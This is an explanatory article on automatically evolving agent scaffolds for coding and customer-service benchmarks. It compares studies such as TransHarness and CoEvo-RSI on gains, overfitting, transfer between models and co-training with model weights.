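Most of the large gains come from a rule against editing test files. The benchmark adds its own tests to the agent's patch, and if the agent has changed the same files, the two conflict and a correct fix scores zero. Haiku had previously edited a test file in 94% of the tasks it solved only after evolution. The figure was 81% for DeepSeek and 21% for GPT-5-mini, which seldom edited test files and whose evolved notes don't contain the rule.

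GPT-5-mini avoided the mistake of editing test files, but not because it was more capable. It was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues used for comparison. Haiku's scaffold would therefore probably do little for GPT-5-mini, or for a future Haiku that also left test files alone. The rule against editing test files would also help less outside this benchmark, since such edits don't normally invalidate a correct fix.

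The scaffolds that helped contained similar advice, such as keeping changes small and running the failing test before submitting, but their commands and file names differed almost completely between languages. With DeepSeek as the solving model, a scaffold evolved for one language improved the score in another in 18 of 20 cases. On average, it achieved 63% of the gain from a scaffold evolved for the second language.

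The worst result came from using a JavaScript scaffold on TypeScript. The reported loss implies a score of about zero, compared with 44.2% for the starting scaffold. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of a rule about checking that the code compiles. But the starting scaffold had no such rule either, so something else in the JavaScript scaffold must have caused most of the loss.

Evolving a scaffold again for a new model may not require an expensive model as the evolver. On the Go tasks, a scaffold written by the small open model GPT-OSS-20B raised DeepSeek's score from 18.5% to 34.2%, and one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised it to 35.6%.

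### Scaffolds that fit only their own benchmark

A scaffold that suits the new model still has to suit the team's next tasks, and it must not spoil what the model already does well. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the second requirement as a formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent solves before a change to the scaffold, r the share of its failures that the change fixes, and q the share of its successes that the change breaks. The net gain is

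gain = (1 − p)r − pq

Suppose a scaffold fixes 30% of an agent's failures and breaks 10% of its successes. An agent that solves half of its tasks gains 10 percentage points. An agent that solves 80% loses 2 points, because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. In practice both rates will also change with the model, but a scaffold that helped an older model could lower the score of a better one.

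Xia and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested them on DeepSWE v1.1, which has 113 long software tasks from entirely different repositories. The table compares four search methods that started from the same recorded attempts and used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the solving model. The columns for fixed and broken attempts give percentages of all attempts.

| Method | Score on DeepSWE | Fixed | Broken | Search tokens (millions) |
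|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 73.2 | – | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 798.1 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 4,226.3 |
| RRSI | 73.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 389.0 |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 132.7 |

Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks it searched and lost 4.1 on the new benchmark. The four methods turned similar numbers of failed attempts into successes, and their scores differ mostly because of how many successes they turned into failures. Some attempts would have changed outcome in a simple rerun.

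The winning method writes advice that appears only when a trigger fires, such as a reminder to look for untested requirements once the agent's own checks have passed. It then replays old attempts to see when each trigger would fire, and discards advice whose trigger would fire almost everywhere or more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Because it runs no new attempts, it used about 133 million tokens, while Self-Harness used 4.2 billion. Neither count includes the 300 recorded attempts that all the methods shared.

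Advice about what to check carried over better than instructions about what to do. When Xia and colleagues replaced the advice with fixed corrections, the score fell to 65.5%, well below the score without search. In one case, a reviewer narrowed an instruction to fix every failing test so that it covered only failures caused by the agent's own change.

The evolved scaffold's lead over the untouched one is still uncertain. In three runs, the gain was 6.2, 3.5 and 0 points, and the 95% interval for the average goes from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8. More support comes from the other models and scaffolds, as scores rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Each model had its own evolved scaffold, so the study did not test moving one scaffold between models.

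### When a newer model arrives

The same study lists public DeepSWE scores for other models in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and Opus 5 scored 74.0%, while GPT-5.5 scored 67.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0% and GPT-6 Astra 74.0%. A new release therefore raised the score by 1 to 15 points, compared with 1.7 to 7.9 points from evolving the scaffold.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra by 2.4 points with its evolved scaffold, but without it, DeepSeek trailed by only 0.8 points, and Astra had no evolved scaffold. In the plain mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek scored 73.2%, ahead of the best evolved scores for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (69.0%) and GLM-5.3 Flash (67.3%). A team using either of those models would have gained more on these tasks by switching to DeepSeek than by evolving the scaffold.

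The customer service results are mixed. On airline tasks, Opus 5 without the memory package scored 89.5%, higher than any other model with the package, but on retail tasks it scored lower than Doubao, GPT-5.6 Sol and several others with the package. A stronger model makes an evolved scaffold unnecessary only if the model no longer makes the mistakes the scaffold corrects.

An elaborate scaffold can also lower a model's score. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 55.8% in Qwen Code, its maker's scaffold, and 63.7% after that scaffold was evolved. It scored 65.5% in mini-SWE-agent, a plain scaffold that was left unchanged. GLM-5.3 Flash also did better in the plain scaffold than in its maker's, whether original or evolved. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, all three models in the study did better in their makers' scaffolds than in the plain one. In Ramp's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception that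 did better in the generic scaffold.

After an upgrade, a team can check for this by running the new model in both the old scaffold and a plain one. This takes far less compute than another search, and it can show whether there is anything left for a search to fix.

### Training the model along with its scaffold

Developers who control the model's weights can also adapt the model to the scaffold. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three approaches with Qwen3.5-9B: evolving the scaffold, training the weights, and doing both. The model had to read the log of a failed run by a team of agents and name the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on one of four held-out test sets, first for the agent and then for the step.

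| Method | Who&When Hand | Who&When Algo | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9 / 15.5 | 50.0 / 31.8 | 57.2 / 49.7 | 25.6 / 4.1 |
| Scaffold only (Meta-Harness) | 46.6 / 15.5 | 57.9 / 45.2 | 40.5 / 55.3 | 51.6 / 9.1 |
| Scaffold only (Self-Harness) | 56.9 / 24.1 | 56.4 / 38.9 | 47.9 / 54.1 | 49.8 / 7.8 |
| Weights only (GRPO) | 37.9 / 17.2 | 57.1 / 37.3 | 62.5 / 63.9 | 44.3 / 35.2 |
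| Weights only (GSPO) | 44.8 / 20.7 | 57.9 / 42.9 | 62.0 / 63.4 | 47.0 / 38.4 |
| Both (CoEvo-RSI) | 68.4 / 29.3 | 62.2 / 44.7 | 69.4 / 57.4 | 70.8 / 28.9 |

Training the weights and evolving the scaffold together was best at naming the agent on all four sets. Training the weights alone was best at finding the step on the last two sets, where evolving the scaffold alone did less well. On Who&When Pro, evolving the scaffold alone made the model worse at naming the agent. The scaffold search chose its candidates using a different set of logs, so this may be another case of a scaffold overfitting to the logs used to select it.

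The weights-only runs and the joint method had similar training budgets. The two weights-only runs, which used reinforcement learning, each sampled 81,600 attempts and trained on all of them. The joint method sampled 74,639 and trained on the 39,395 that succeeded. It also ran its candidate scaffolds on 200 validation logs, and the training counts don't appear to include those runs. Each scaffold-only search tried eight candidates in each of ten rounds and ran each candidate twice on the same 200 logs, which comes to about 32,000 attempts if every round had all eight candidates.

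With both kinds of improvement, the 9B model named the agent more accurately than much larger models without a scaffold on three of the four sets, and found the step more accurately on two. Su and colleagues also tested a database task in which the agent should write a query only if the user has permission to see the data. In this task, some of the larger models had general-purpose scaffolds too. On databases like those in its training, the 9B model answered 80.9% of the permitted requests correctly, compared with 80.3% for the best larger model. On a new collection of databases, it answered 60.2% correctly, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 62.9% by itself and 74.9% with the OpenCode scaffold.

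The database task also showed that a scaffold can depend closely on one version of a model. Su and colleagues paired the scaffold from each of ten rounds with the saved versions of the 9B model and counted how often the model broke the scaffold's rules for calling tools. The version from round 3 had fairly high error rates with the scaffolds from rounds 4 to 9 but the lowest rate of any version with the final scaffold, and that pair achieved the 80.9%. The error rates are on a relative scale, so the actual differences may be small, and a low rate doesn't guarantee a good answer. Still, a vendor's update could make a model work less well with its existing scaffold, even if the new version is better overall.
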